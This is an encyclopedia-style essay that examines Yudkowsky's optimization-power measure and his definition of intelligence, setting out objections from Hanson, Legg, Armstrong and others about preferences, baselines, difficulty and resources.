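# Critiques of optimization power as a measure of general intelligence

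## What optimization power measures, and what was claimed for it

Optimization power measures how well a mind, or a process that produces similar results, brings about outcomes that rank high in its own preferences. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in a series of blog posts in 2008. It is calculated from the share of all possible outcomes that would have been at least as good as the one achieved. A smaller share means greater power, and each halving of the share adds one bit. Yudkowsky then used the measure to define intelligence as efficient optimization across many kinds of problems. Critics have objected to both the measure and the definition, and an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other.

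### Comparing minds without a human yardstick

Yudkowsky wanted a scale that could compare a chess program, an engineer and natural selection. An IQ test can't do this because it only ranks people against other people. In a June 2008 essay, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he treated human intelligence and natural selection as two examples of a process that hits very small targets in a large space of possibilities. He granted that this description fits both only approximately, since neither evolution nor people have consistent preferences.

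The idea starts from Yudkowsky's (2008) claim, in *Optimization*, that an optimizing process is distinguished by an outcome that is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, cannot foresee its moves but can foresee that it will win. With a billiards shot, nobody can normally predict where the balls will stop without following every collision. His post *Belief in Intelligence*, from the following month, makes the same point about Garry Kasparov. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means assigning more probability to the huge class of final positions in which he wins.

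A measure built on this idea depends only on the outcome, not on the neurons, genes or source code that produced it. It can therefore cover both evolution and engineers, but several critics complain that it leaves out how the outcome came about.

Yudkowsky's standard example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost every other arrangement of those atoms is not a vehicle. Even among the arrangements that do drive, most are worse. For instance, shuffling the parts of the air conditioner nearly always produces a car with no air conditioning. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but it is optimized, because its designers had to hit a tiny region of the design space to get a working car of that quality. Optimization power measures how small that region is.

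### The definition, step by step

The calculation needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better that does not say how much better one is than another. The other is an outcome measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of possible outcomes. In the simplest case the rule is to count them equally, and then the procedure runs:

1. List every possible outcome.
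2. Rank them by the preferences of the process, allowing ties.
3. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, including that one.
4. Divide by the number of all outcomes.
5. Take the base-two logarithm and reverse its sign.

For an outcome x, this gives

OP(x) = −log<sub>2</sub>(number of outcomes that rank at least as high as x / number of all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a May 2023 review of this and rival proposals, compares the ambition with Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon gave the vague word "information" a unit that works in any setting, and the hope was to do the same for "optimization".

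A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's fuller statement of 27 October 2008, worked through the example of a puzzle like a tiny Rubik's cube, with eight possible states. One state is best, one is second best, and the other six are equally bad.

| Final state | States at least as good | Share of all states | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
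| Any of the other six | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

The six bad states score zero because every state is at least as good as they are. The second-best state scores 2 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or far worse, because a ranking doesn't measure the gap between them.

If only one possible outcome in a million is as good as the result achieved, the formula gives log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Yudkowsky chose a logarithm because real achievements are far rarer than one in a million, or even one in a trillion (about 40 bits). Randomly reshuffling the letters of a book, for example, would take vastly more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

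*How to measure optimisation power*, a later post that works from the same one-in-a-million case, asks what "a million random tries" is supposed to mean. Yudkowsky offered two readings of the number: the improbability of doing as well by random selection from the list of outcomes, and how surprised an observer should be who believed that no optimizer was present. These agree only if the world, left alone, would produce every outcome equally often. Suppose the eight-state puzzle falls into its best state half the time when someone drops it. Counting the states equally still gives 3 bits for the best state, but the observer's surprise is only 1 bit. Some later measures therefore replace the equal count with a baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold without the optimizer.

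When a plan's results are uncertain, a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a safe second-best outcome is better than a gamble on the best one. Yudkowsky therefore added a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that it also shows how much better one outcome is than another. The measure then counts the possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. The observer has to supply the probabilities, so the measure will underrate a mind whose probabilities are better than the observer's. According to Yudkowsky, the main sign of this is that the mind keeps doing better, on average, than the observer expected its plans to do.

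### Three claims of increasing strength

The posts claim that bits measure how improbable a result is, that bits also measure the power of the process that produced it, and that intelligence is this power used efficiently across many domains. A reader can accept the first claim without accepting the other two.

The claim about results is close to arithmetic. Once someone has fixed the preference ordering and the outcome measure, the number follows, so a critic can dispute only those two choices. Yudkowsky also drew a further conclusion, that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result, which chance alone would match or beat once in 1,024 tries, is evidence *against* an optimizer.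 The commenter is right, because weighing the evidence requires the probability of the result both with and without an optimizer, and the formula gives at best the second. The claim about results still holds, since the result was improbable by chance.

The calculation measures an event, but in *Optimization* Yudkowsky introduced it as a way "to quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process", which is the event's cause. A machine that always solves the eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle again and we treat the two rounds as one system, there are 64 joint outcomes, one of them best, and the machine scores 6 bits. This additivity is convenient when an agent works on two separate problems, but it seems wrong to conclude that a puzzle-solving machine grows more powerful each time someone uses it.

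The reader who devised the puzzle saw a further difficulty. A less reliable machine might reach the second-best state twice and the best state once, for 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, an average of 7/3. If it solves the puzzle almost every time in the long run, those three rounds were bad luck and the average understates its performance. The reader proposed calling the figure for a single occasion "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the average expected over all the results the machine might produce. Researchers at Dovetail, who write about the theory of optimizing systems, distinguish optimization, which they measure in bits, from optimization power, which they define as optimization per unit of time, as physicists define power as energy per unit of time. Both proposals are sensible additions to the 2008 formula, which has no term for chance variation in performance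 or for time.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had already worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence, challenged the same claim in the comments on *Optimization*. He argued that a tiny target can be trivial to find, so a very simple algorithm can earn a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. He was disputing whether the improbability of an outcome shows the strength of the process that produced it, not how that improbability is calculated. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a problem should not be confused with the optimization power exerted in solving it, nor that power with the intelligence used. A few weeks later he applied this view even to a program that plays provably perfect checkers from the opening position, calling it the maximally powerful optimizer for that domain, though perhaps not the most efficient. "Power" in these posts is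 therefore a technical term for effect on outcomes, and readers who take it to mean "ability" will think the claim bolder than it is.

Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends with the claim that intelligence "is efficient cross-domain optimization". The economist Robin Hanson immediately asked how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky promised a fuller answer the next day, but clarified that he did not directly equate intelligence with bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain.

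The definition includes "efficient" because of natural selection, which built butterflies that no human engineer can yet match. Yudkowsky still called natural selection stupid by human standards, because it needed a global ecosystem of millions of species and enormous stretches of time, while engineers need far less. For the same reason, he rejected a colleague's suggestion to gauge an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, which are resources the system uses. He suggested measuring optimization power and dividing it by the resources used, which brings its own problems. The definition includes "cross-domain" because of animals like the bee and the beaver. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to do the other's job, whereas people make an immense range of artifacts that evolution never prepared them to make.

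This definition answers one objection. A commenter called Nominull complained that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, then cutting off a man's limbs makes him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent. Nominull's objection would defeat a theory that identified intelligence with raw bits, but Yudkowsky did not hold that theory. Objections to his actual definition have to challenge the efficiency ratio, the idea that performance can be totaled across unlike domains, or the claim that bits measure the strength of a process. The definition of intelligence depends on that last claim, because if bits do not measure strength, dividing them by resources will not help. But optimization power could be a sound quantity even if nobody ever finds a good way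 to turn it into a measure of intelligence.

Yudkowsky thought the word "intelligence" was unnecessary for some purposes. He wrote in *Optimization* that if an AI wiped out humanity, calling the machine "not really intelligent" would make no difference to the people it killed. In his view, an AI's capacity to harm or benefit people on a global scale depends on how strongly it can steer the future.

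In his 2008 debate with Hanson over rapid AI self-improvement, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record it, Yudkowsky used the concept of optimization power to argue that an AI able to redesign itself might improve far faster than past economic growth would suggest. He argued that evolution and human brains had supplied optimization at a roughly constant rate, while such an AI would turn its products back into more optimization power. Hanson replied that this theory was new and untested, that the fossil record and the origins of farming and industry gave it little support, and that long-established work on innovation and growth was a better guide.

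### Yudkowsky's own caveats

Yudkowsky wrote that optimization power cannot be measured exactly outside small, formal domains such as board games and toy puzzles. He compared it to perfect Bayesian updating (revising every belief exactly as probability theory requires) and perfect maximization of expected utility, which nobody can fully carry out but which still serve as standards for practical methods. The comparison answers the objection that optimization power is impossible to compute, but it does not establish that optimization power is the right ideal to approximate. Without exact measurements, people who disagree about whether bits track the power of real minds also cannot settle the question by measuring them.

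Optimization power sometimes cannot be measured even in principle. In biology, for example, gene variant A can beat variant B, which beats C, which beats A. No ranking fits such a cycle, so Yudkowsky concluded that a system that merely goes around it cannot be interpreted as optimizing.

Yudkowsky's longest caveat concerns what he called impressiveness. People give little credit for a solution that comes to them without effort, even one that a chimpanzee or a snail would never find. He thought this was one reason so many people said that AI had made no progress, because programs still fell short of the solutions humans find obvious and so looked stupid. People also give credit for a method only once. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked, but the machine still had to search for good moves in every game, and Yudkowsky insisted on comparing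 Kasparov with Deep Blue, not with its programmers.

Impressiveness, then, depends on how people search and what they already know. Yudkowsky wanted to explain it by optimization power plus facts about people, not the other way around. That gives him a reply to anyone who simply finds a high-scoring result unimpressive. It also commits him to treating how easy a problem seems as largely a fact about the observer. Legg had heard this argument and did not accept it.

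## Preferences, outcome spaces and difficulty

The formula needs a preference ordering and an outcome measure to produce a number. Robin Hanson was the first critic to raise this issue, in a comment on *Optimization*. He wrote that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences (an advance assumption about which ones are likely), "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". He found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice.

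### Reading a goal into anything

Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails, one of about 1.07 billion possible sequences. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, only that one outcome was good enough, and the optimization power score is 30 bits. If nobody preferred any sequence to another, they all rank equally and the score is 0.

We can't measure optimization power by always assuming the preferences that give the highest score, because everyone's goal would then be to make the world follow the laws of physics, and everyone would succeed perfectly. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* raised both the idea and this objection.

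Yudkowsky's answer is that a goal has to shorten the description of what happens. Sending a friend the coin results as a plain string takes 30 bits. Reporting that a mind wanted a certain string and got it takes slightly more, because naming the string still takes about 30 bits and describing the mind adds a few, so the mind should be left out. If the next 30 flips produce the same string, the plain report grows to 60 bits while the report that includes a mind stays a little over 30, so including the mind now shortens the description. He told Hanson roughly the same thing, that the things we usefully call optimizers mostly have preferences that outlast our repeated observations of them, and that things of the same kind, such as humans, often want similar things. He thought that a suspicion of such stability was enough of a prior even for dealing with aliens.

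In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky added that a shorter description isn't quite enough, and that there must also be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. For example, if a coin always lands heads, "the coin always lands heads" is as short as "the coin wants to land heads" and describes its behavior equally well. Goals are useful for describing a system when we can still predict where it will end up after disturbing it and losing track of its intermediate steps.

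Alex Altair, who writes on the theory of optimization, reached a similar answer through Bayes' theorem in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023). His example is 20 heads in a row, which a fair coin produces about once in a million tries and a coin rigged to land heads produces every time. Even if only one coin in a thousand were rigged this way, the odds after 20 heads would be about a thousand to one that this coin is rigged. A coin could also be rigged to produce a particular jumbled string, but the prior probability of that is so small that it cancels the perfect fit. To say in general which outcomes are special, Altair turned to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an outcome. The binary digits of pi, for example, look random, but a short program can print them. The draft still lacks the step that would best answer Hanson, an argument that optimizing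 for any computable goal lowers this complexity.

The description-length reply deals with the jumbled string, but it helps much less in choosing between two short goals. Suppose a machine always leaves the eight-state puzzle in its second-best state. It scores 2 bits if it is aiming for the best state and falling short, and 3 bits if it is aiming for the state it reaches. The second account gives the shorter description because it predicts the final state exactly, so applying the rule tends to mistake the result of a consistent failure for the machine's goal. The builder's notes might correct the mistake, but they are evidence about how the machine works, which an outcome-only measure was meant not to need.

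A similar problem arises with preference cycles, which Yudkowsky said cannot count as optimizing. Whether there is a preference ordering to find depends partly on what we count as an outcome. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time. The prisoner looks inconsistent if we rank the three items, but is managing well if we rank whole days.

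Even when we know an AI's goal for certain, the basic formula can leave out everything that makes the AI alarming. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI that cares only that a particular coin does not land heads on its next flip. About half of all outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can score at most about 1 bit. It gets the same score if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) to power an endless search for evidence that the coin somehow survived. Yudkowsky's version for uncertain plans would help a little, since few plans make the result as certain as this one does, but the score would then depend on which plans the observer lists.

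### A ranking has no distances

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worried that an AI could get a huge optimization power score for an outcome that is barely better. In *How to measure optimisation power* he described an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better. Such an AI, he wrote, "is not one to fear". He later gave an example of the reverse, in which a huge gain in value leaves the score unchanged. If eight equally likely outcomes are worth 0 to 7, reaching the best one scores 3 bits, and it still scores 3 bits if its value rises from 7 to ten trillion.

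One commenter replied that this is a feature, because if a vastly harder search yields only a slight improvement, little optimization is possible in that direction and the AI is not at fault. Another gave a case where half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. One bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01, because the problem is easy to solve approximately.

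Both replies are right about the search, but they concede Armstrong's point about danger. Yudkowsky wanted to use optimization power to measure how much an AI could harm or benefit people, which requires knowing what difference the extra bits make to the outcome. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) likewise argues that a definition based only on a ranking is quite limiting.

Altair defends the ranking for a narrower purpose. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he separates optimization, which only moves a state up an ordering, from agency, which involves choosing between gambles and so needs a utility function. Natural selection never makes such a choice; it produces mutations, and some of them die out. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the ranking cannot describe the minds that most of the debate is about.

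### Changing the score by redescribing the failures

Even when everyone agrees about the preferences, the score depends on the outcome measure. Suppose a task can end in success or failure, and each outcome counts equally. Success is one of two outcomes, so it scores 1 bit. If someone then distinguishes 1,023 ways of failing, success is one of 1,024 outcomes, and the same event scores 10 bits.

In Armstrong's example, an agent has to print a non-negative whole number, wants it to be as small as possible, and so prints 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer is limited to ten digits and about 66 if it is limited to twenty, although the solution is equally obvious. Tim Tyler, a frequent critic in the comments on *Optimization*, complained that the score was mostly a function of the size of the problem space and asked why it should be called "power" and not, say, "factor". Infinite spaces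 cause a worse problem. If the outcomes are all the whole numbers and bigger is better, only finitely many numbers rank below any answer. Practically the whole space is then at least as good as that answer, so a million and a trillion both score 0 bits.

A baseline solves this part of the problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which describes what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Dividing the failures more finely doesn't change the default probability of success, so a success with a default probability of one half still scores 1 bit.

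The review then tried to include the utility distances that Armstrong missed. Its proposal measures each outcome's utility from the worst outcome and weights it by the outcome's default probability. The score then depends on the share of the total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, the best one supplies 10/11 of the total and scores about 0.14 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome worth minus a billion, with zero probability, cuts the best outcome's share to about a third and raises its score to about 1.58 bits, which is what the plain ranking gives. The review wrongly claims that the imaginary outcome can push the score arbitrarily low, but it was right to reject the proposal, because an impossible outcome should not change the score.

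Three months later the same writers set out formally what a measure using utilities should do:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should produce only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, should change nothing, since neither affects any choice.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero.
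- An action with higher expected utility should score higher.
- The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its parts, weighted by their probabilities.

They proved that any measure meeting all of these conditions is expected utility, rescaled and shifted so that the default scores zero. In the proof, the last condition means that the measure averages scores assigned to individual outcomes, and the fourth means that these averages rank gambles exactly as expected utility does. By a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two such scales can differ only in their unit and zero point.

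The demands on the list do not contradict each other, but they seem to leave nothing to discover that would be new in the way Shannon's bits were. The paper calls this moderately strong evidence rather than proof of impossibility, because a cleverly chosen unit might still be interesting.

Yudkowsky's measure violates several of the conditions. For example, if three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle one for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the best and the worst averages a higher score, 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2 and the agent would turn it down.

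One way out, credited to Scott Garrabrant, is to drop the averaging condition. The score becomes the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce an expected utility at least as high. This meets the other conditions, but individual outcomes no longer have scores to average. A reader questioned the conditions themselves, asking why getting away with an armed robbery should be assumed to take less optimization power than a menial job just because it may bring in less money. Agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are) also has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, according to *Defining optimization*, although people tend to feel that they know one when they see it.

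### The world without the agent

All of these repairs need a baseline for what the world would be like without the agent, which is hard to define. Suppose a driver takes a passenger to the airport. If the taxi firm would otherwise have sent someone else, the passenger arrives in the baseline too, and the driver scores almost nothing. To get a sensible score, we have to imagine the same car turning at random at every junction. This baseline removes the driver's purpose but keeps the car, the streets and the passenger. To construct it, we must already know which parts of the world make up the agent, so we can't use the measure to find agents.

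Armstrong also noticed in June 2012 that a final state of the world includes the agent, so the "same" state without the agent is strictly a different state. We therefore have to match up worlds that are alike apart from the agent, including some that the agent would never have allowed. He concluded that the measure needs some rule about which details to ignore.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that the better you understand an agent, the less its results surprise you, so understanding the agent seems to make its results less optimized. The reply was that you should calculate the surprise as if you believed no optimizer were present, whatever you actually know. This answers the objection only if we can say what we would expect to happen without an optimizer.

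A second reader thought that finding the default distribution was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley but hard in a desert. A baseline can reflect this by making tacos less probable in deserts, but whoever assigns those probabilities has already worked out which tasks are hard, which is close to what optimization power was meant to measure.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

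Shane Legg's objection, that a small target isn't necessarily hard to find, would stand even if everyone agreed on the preferences and the baseline. A tiny target is trivial to find in a large, smooth space where every slope leads toward the best point, while a bigger target can be practically impossible to find in a smaller space that has little structure or slopes that lead the wrong way. Phil Goetz, another commenter on *Optimization*, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero. Each added dimension or extension of the range raises the score for solving this problem, but the problem stays just as easy.

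A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, but a few lines of code can produce either string. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but producing one takes a much more sophisticated program.

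A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two tasks. The first is subtraction: given two numbers, find what to add to the first to reach the second. The second is Boolean satisfiability: given a logical formula, find true-or-false values for its variables that make it true. Nobody knows a fast method for the second task that works for every formula. If each task has exactly one right answer, 1,000 bits long, a pocket calculator scores 1,000 bits on the first, and a machine that could quickly solve every case of the second would score the same. The commenter concluded that the chance of succeeding at random tells you little about how sophisticated an algorithm is.

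Legg told Yudkowsky that only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could deny this. The theorem shows that all search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If every assignment of values to options is equally likely, testing some options gives you no information about the rest. Any order of search then takes an average of 512.5 tests to find a good option among 1,024 if there is only one, and about 256 if there are three. Difficulty would depend only on the size of the target, so bits would measure it. Real problems have slopes and patterns that a search can exploit, so the same number of bits can take very different amounts of work. Yudkowsky can't use the theorem to reject Legg's point, because he cites these theorems as showing that thinking would be useless in a universe of maximum disorder.

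He instead separated difficulty from power, and power from intelligence. How difficult a task seems depends on who is looking. To a much better programmer than any human, writing Deep Blue might be as easy as computing the Fibonacci sequence, but the finished program would play chess exactly as well. The Newton-Raphson method for solving equations was once a brilliant innovation and is now routine. On this view, the person who finds the 10-million-bit string easy has already invented a short program without noticing the effort. If you could only submit random strings and be told yes or no, the matching-bits task would be harder.

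The Deep Blue argument refutes the view that a program is weak because its author found it easy to write. The random-string argument is less convincing. Another commenter answered that a judge who only says yes or no has changed the problem. If the judge counts the mismatches, you can fix the string one bit at a time and finish after at most about 10 million tests, but the song remains much harder.

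The satisfiability example is even more awkward, because the number of steps the best known method needs is unrelated to how obvious the answer looks to an onlooker. Yudkowsky conceded in late October 2008 that some spaces are easier to search than others. He preferred to treat the ease of finding an algorithm that searches the space as a separate question, and noted that ease has no absolute scale. For example, natural selection climbs a smooth slope in small steps, while a human calculates where the top is and goes straight there.

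A different outcome measure might account for difficulty. Yudkowsky suggested something like this, comparing it to a hunt for lost keys, where you look first in the most likely places. A measure could give the most weight to whatever a searcher would try first, so that obvious solutions count for few bits. But each searcher would then need its own measure, and he warned that whoever chooses one brings their own intelligence into the problem. Legg had made a related point to another reader. He said any problem becomes easy if you list the options from best to worst and pick the first, but writing that list requires solving the problem.

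Yudkowsky's claim about improbable results, one of his three, holds provided that anyone who quotes a number also states the preferences and the baseline behind it. His claim about the power of a process holds only in his technical sense of power, which is the effect of the process on outcomes. Power in this sense does not measure how capable the process is, because the calculator and the satisfiability machine get the same score.

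The definition of intelligence inherits that failure, and dividing by resources makes it worse. The few lines of code that print ten million zeros score 9,999,999 bits with almost no computation, so their ratio of optimization power to resources is very high. Only the "cross-domain" requirement keeps the program from counting as highly intelligent, since it can do nothing else. Yudkowsky came close to saying this when he told Legg that optimization isn't really interesting until it has to cross multiple or unknown domains.

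## Power, resources and the idea of a single intelligence quantity

The "cross-domain" requirement excludes a program that can only print zeros, but not money, which helps its owner reach almost any goal. A billionaire who wants a house on a particular cliff will probably get one, and chance alone would almost never put it there. Robin Hanson therefore asked in 2008 how intelligence, if defined as efficient cross-domain optimization, differs from wealth and power.

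### A bank password and a machine without hands

One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined that the village idiot learns the password to an enormous, abandoned online bank account. The idiot can now reach far less likely goals than Einstein can, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. The password is in the idiot's head, so the case can't be explained by saying that intelligence is what people have in their heads and wealth is what they have outside them. The idiot's advantage lies in thinking of actions that don't occur to Einstein, most of which start with logging in to the account.

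The other reader imagined a vastly intelligent AI on a computer with sensors and a power supply but no internet connection, human contact or robot arm. It can work out what it would do if it could act, but it can't steer the world toward any outcome. Optimization power depends on outcomes, so the AI's thinking doesn't count toward it.

Someone else asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if no human moved its pieces. One reply was that without any output, you couldn't tell Deep Blue from a heavy metal box. Another was a joke about a tree that plays excellent chess but has no way to communicate. The joke is a fair criticism of anyone who credits a silent object with a hidden talent, but it is about evidence for an ability rather than the ability itself. If an engineer connected a screen to Deep Blue, it would play well because of the program it was already running.

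An obvious fix is to ask what a system would achieve with a standard set of means. Yudkowsky (2008) himself leaned towards this approach in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One of his criteria for a good definition was that anything unable to make a simple wagon, despite having hands and wanting to make one, should not score highly. IQ tests similarly forbid mechanical aids and give everyone the same time. But there is no agreed set of means for machines. One AI might do better with a robot arm and another with an internet connection, so their ranking could depend on which we imagine giving them.

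### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's promised answer to Hanson relied on the word "efficient", meaning optimization power divided by the resources used. If the fortune counts as a resource, the idiot's many bits are divided by a huge number and the score drops. But this works only if the password counts as wealth rather than knowledge. If we count only a brain and a dozen memorized characters as resources, the idiot scores as one of the most efficient minds alive. Dividing by resources can't help the isolated AI, because its optimization power is zero and its score therefore stays at zero.

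Dividing optimization power by resources was mainly meant to stop natural selection from looking as intelligent as people. Yudkowsky wrote that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. That seems right, but a simple ratio expresses it poorly, even when the resource is easy to count.

Suppose a machine only tries options at random and keeps the best one. The best of N tries typically ranks in about the top 1/N of all options, so the machine scores about log<sub>2</sub> N bits of optimization power.

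| Random tries | Optimization power | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 10 bits | about 0.01 |
| 1,048,576 | about 20 bits | about 0.00002 |

The bits per try fall 512-fold, though the machine is doing what it did before. It would get the most bits per try by guessing once and stopping.

The same arithmetic explains a judgment in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the ratio of bits to operations can't. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the second was probably better designed. Random search would need about a trillion tries to reach 40 bits and about a trillion trillion to reach 80, while the second mind used only twice as many operations as the first.

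Subtracting log<sub>2</sub> of the number of tries from the bits achieved would work better than dividing. Random search would then score about zero however long it ran, and natural selection would lose about 146 bits for its 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. But this corrects only for tries. It can't adjust for a system's memory, energy or money.

Even a perfect measure of efficiency might not measure intelligence. One reader compared an AI that fills a supercomputer and thinks at a third-grade level with a phone-sized AI that uses a thousandth of the resources and thinks at a second-grade level. The phone-sized AI is much more efficient, but we would still call the supercomputer AI more intelligent. The reader also noted that efficiency and power differ in heat engines. Computer Go contests reward performance more than efficiency, since entrants bring their own hardware and get little extra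 credit for playing on an Apple II.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He called dividing by total resources "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources, and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering. One mind would then rank above another if it did better with the same resources, and some pairs would have no ranking. The phone and the supercomputer could not be ranked until somebody ran the phone's program on the supercomputer. This is a sensible fallback, but it does not provide the single number that the definition seemed to offer.

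### Hanson's production function

Hanson told Yudkowsky that the ratio "really won't do" and that he should think like an economist. A production function describes how output on a task depends on each input and each feature of the producer. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on land, labor and fertilizer, and on the farmer's skill. The partial derivative for fertilizer is the extra harvest from a little more fertilizer when everything else stays the same.

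Measuring intelligence by how much extra resources add to achievement helps with two hard cases, the idiot with enormous resources and the isolated AI with none. In the simplest model, achievement equals resources multiplied by intelligence, so the idiot achieves a lot and the AI achieves nothing. The partial derivative of achievement with respect to resources is intelligence, so an extra dollar adds little to what the idiot achieves, while an extra robot arm adds a great deal to what the AI achieves.

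The formula separates resources from intelligence only because we wrote it that way. Hanson said the hard part was grouping many different tasks into a few kinds, grouping the inputs and features in the same way, and then deciding which of them count as "intelligence". He noted that many researchers had studied how people's output varies with IQ, both when other inputs are in a normal range and when they differ widely, and that even this was pretty hard. He had no idea how to extend it to arbitrary systems doing a very wide range of tasks.

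Yudkowsky asked how an economist would measure output such as a hypothesis, a drug design or an economic rescue plan. He thought that relying on market prices, the usual answer, only leaves the problem to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. Prices also can't be used to answer a question like "How smart is a human economy?", because the economy being judged sets them. Information is especially hard to value, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one.

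He also argued that an intelligent system departs from the production diagram by finding another route to what it ultimately wants, and drops the intermediate tasks that the economist was measuring. It might even abolish money. He compared this to taking the opponent's queen off the board, which is illegal in chess but would count as creative in real life.

We can't infer the right resource values from the system's own behavior either. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that a well-designed AI should spread a resource such as computing power so that moving a little of it between tasks gains nothing. But suppose we see a mind that would rather have two units of processing power than one unit of memory. Memory may be worth twice as much, or the mind may be twice as bad at using processing power. We can't tell which without already knowing how intelligent the mind is.

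Hanson replied that even if output is measured Yudkowsky's way, as a reduction in the space of possible outcomes, dividing it by "resources" still makes little sense, and that inputs are harder to group without a market. Yudkowsky objected that a partial derivative is also a division, of marginal output by marginal resource. But a partial derivative divides by only one kind of input at a time. Yudkowsky's ratio needs a single total for time, memory, energy and experiments, which have no common unit without prices.

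Hanson has the stronger argument on method. The two proposals are compatible, since bits could be the output of a production function. But Yudkowsky's point about new routes limits what such a function can predict, because nobody can list in advance the inputs that a more inventive system will find a use for.

### Whether there is one thing to measure

The difficulty of choosing which features to call "intelligence" led Hanson to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. In his essay *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", gets better at health, business, politics, war and improving the theory itself, and soon rules the world. The story is silly because "betterness" is mostly a word for what we want, not something we could discover and increase. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is similar.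 An intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, and making it broadly smarter means improving many of them.

He allows one exception. If a drug has left someone hardly able to think, removing the drug improves nearly everything at once. But that only removes an obstacle, and he thinks theories that improve many different abilities are rare.

One reader called the comparison a straw man because a better cup of tea and a better car have no mechanism in common, while many kinds of intelligent behavior might. Another suggested inductive inference (learning general patterns from examples) as the shared mechanism, since it is useful almost everywhere and already has a powerful mathematical theory. These are good replies to the parody because they make a shared mechanism plausible, but they don't show that it accounts for most of the difference between one mind and another.

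In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), also in *Our Future*, Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He compares someone who expects one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. On this view intelligence can still be given a number, but that number is an average, like a price index, and raising it takes thousands of separate improvements.

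Hanson also objected to how Yudkowsky had arrived at his concept. In 2008, the two argued in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* over whether untested concepts like this one could support forecasts about AI. Hanson wrote that December that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so they should prove useful on familiar cases before being applied to remote ones. For example, an account of genius should first explain ordinary flashes of insight. He later repeated this advice in *Vet Abstractions* and called it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

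Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts tested beforehand. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to foresee it well. Yudkowsky also asked what makes a model "vetted", given that Hanson's own model of growth with machine intelligence added new assumptions to the standard one. Hanson answered that vetting is a matter of degree. In a 2013 post included in their debate volume, he granted that a new problem may need new concepts, but said this was hardly a reason to largely ignore the old ones.

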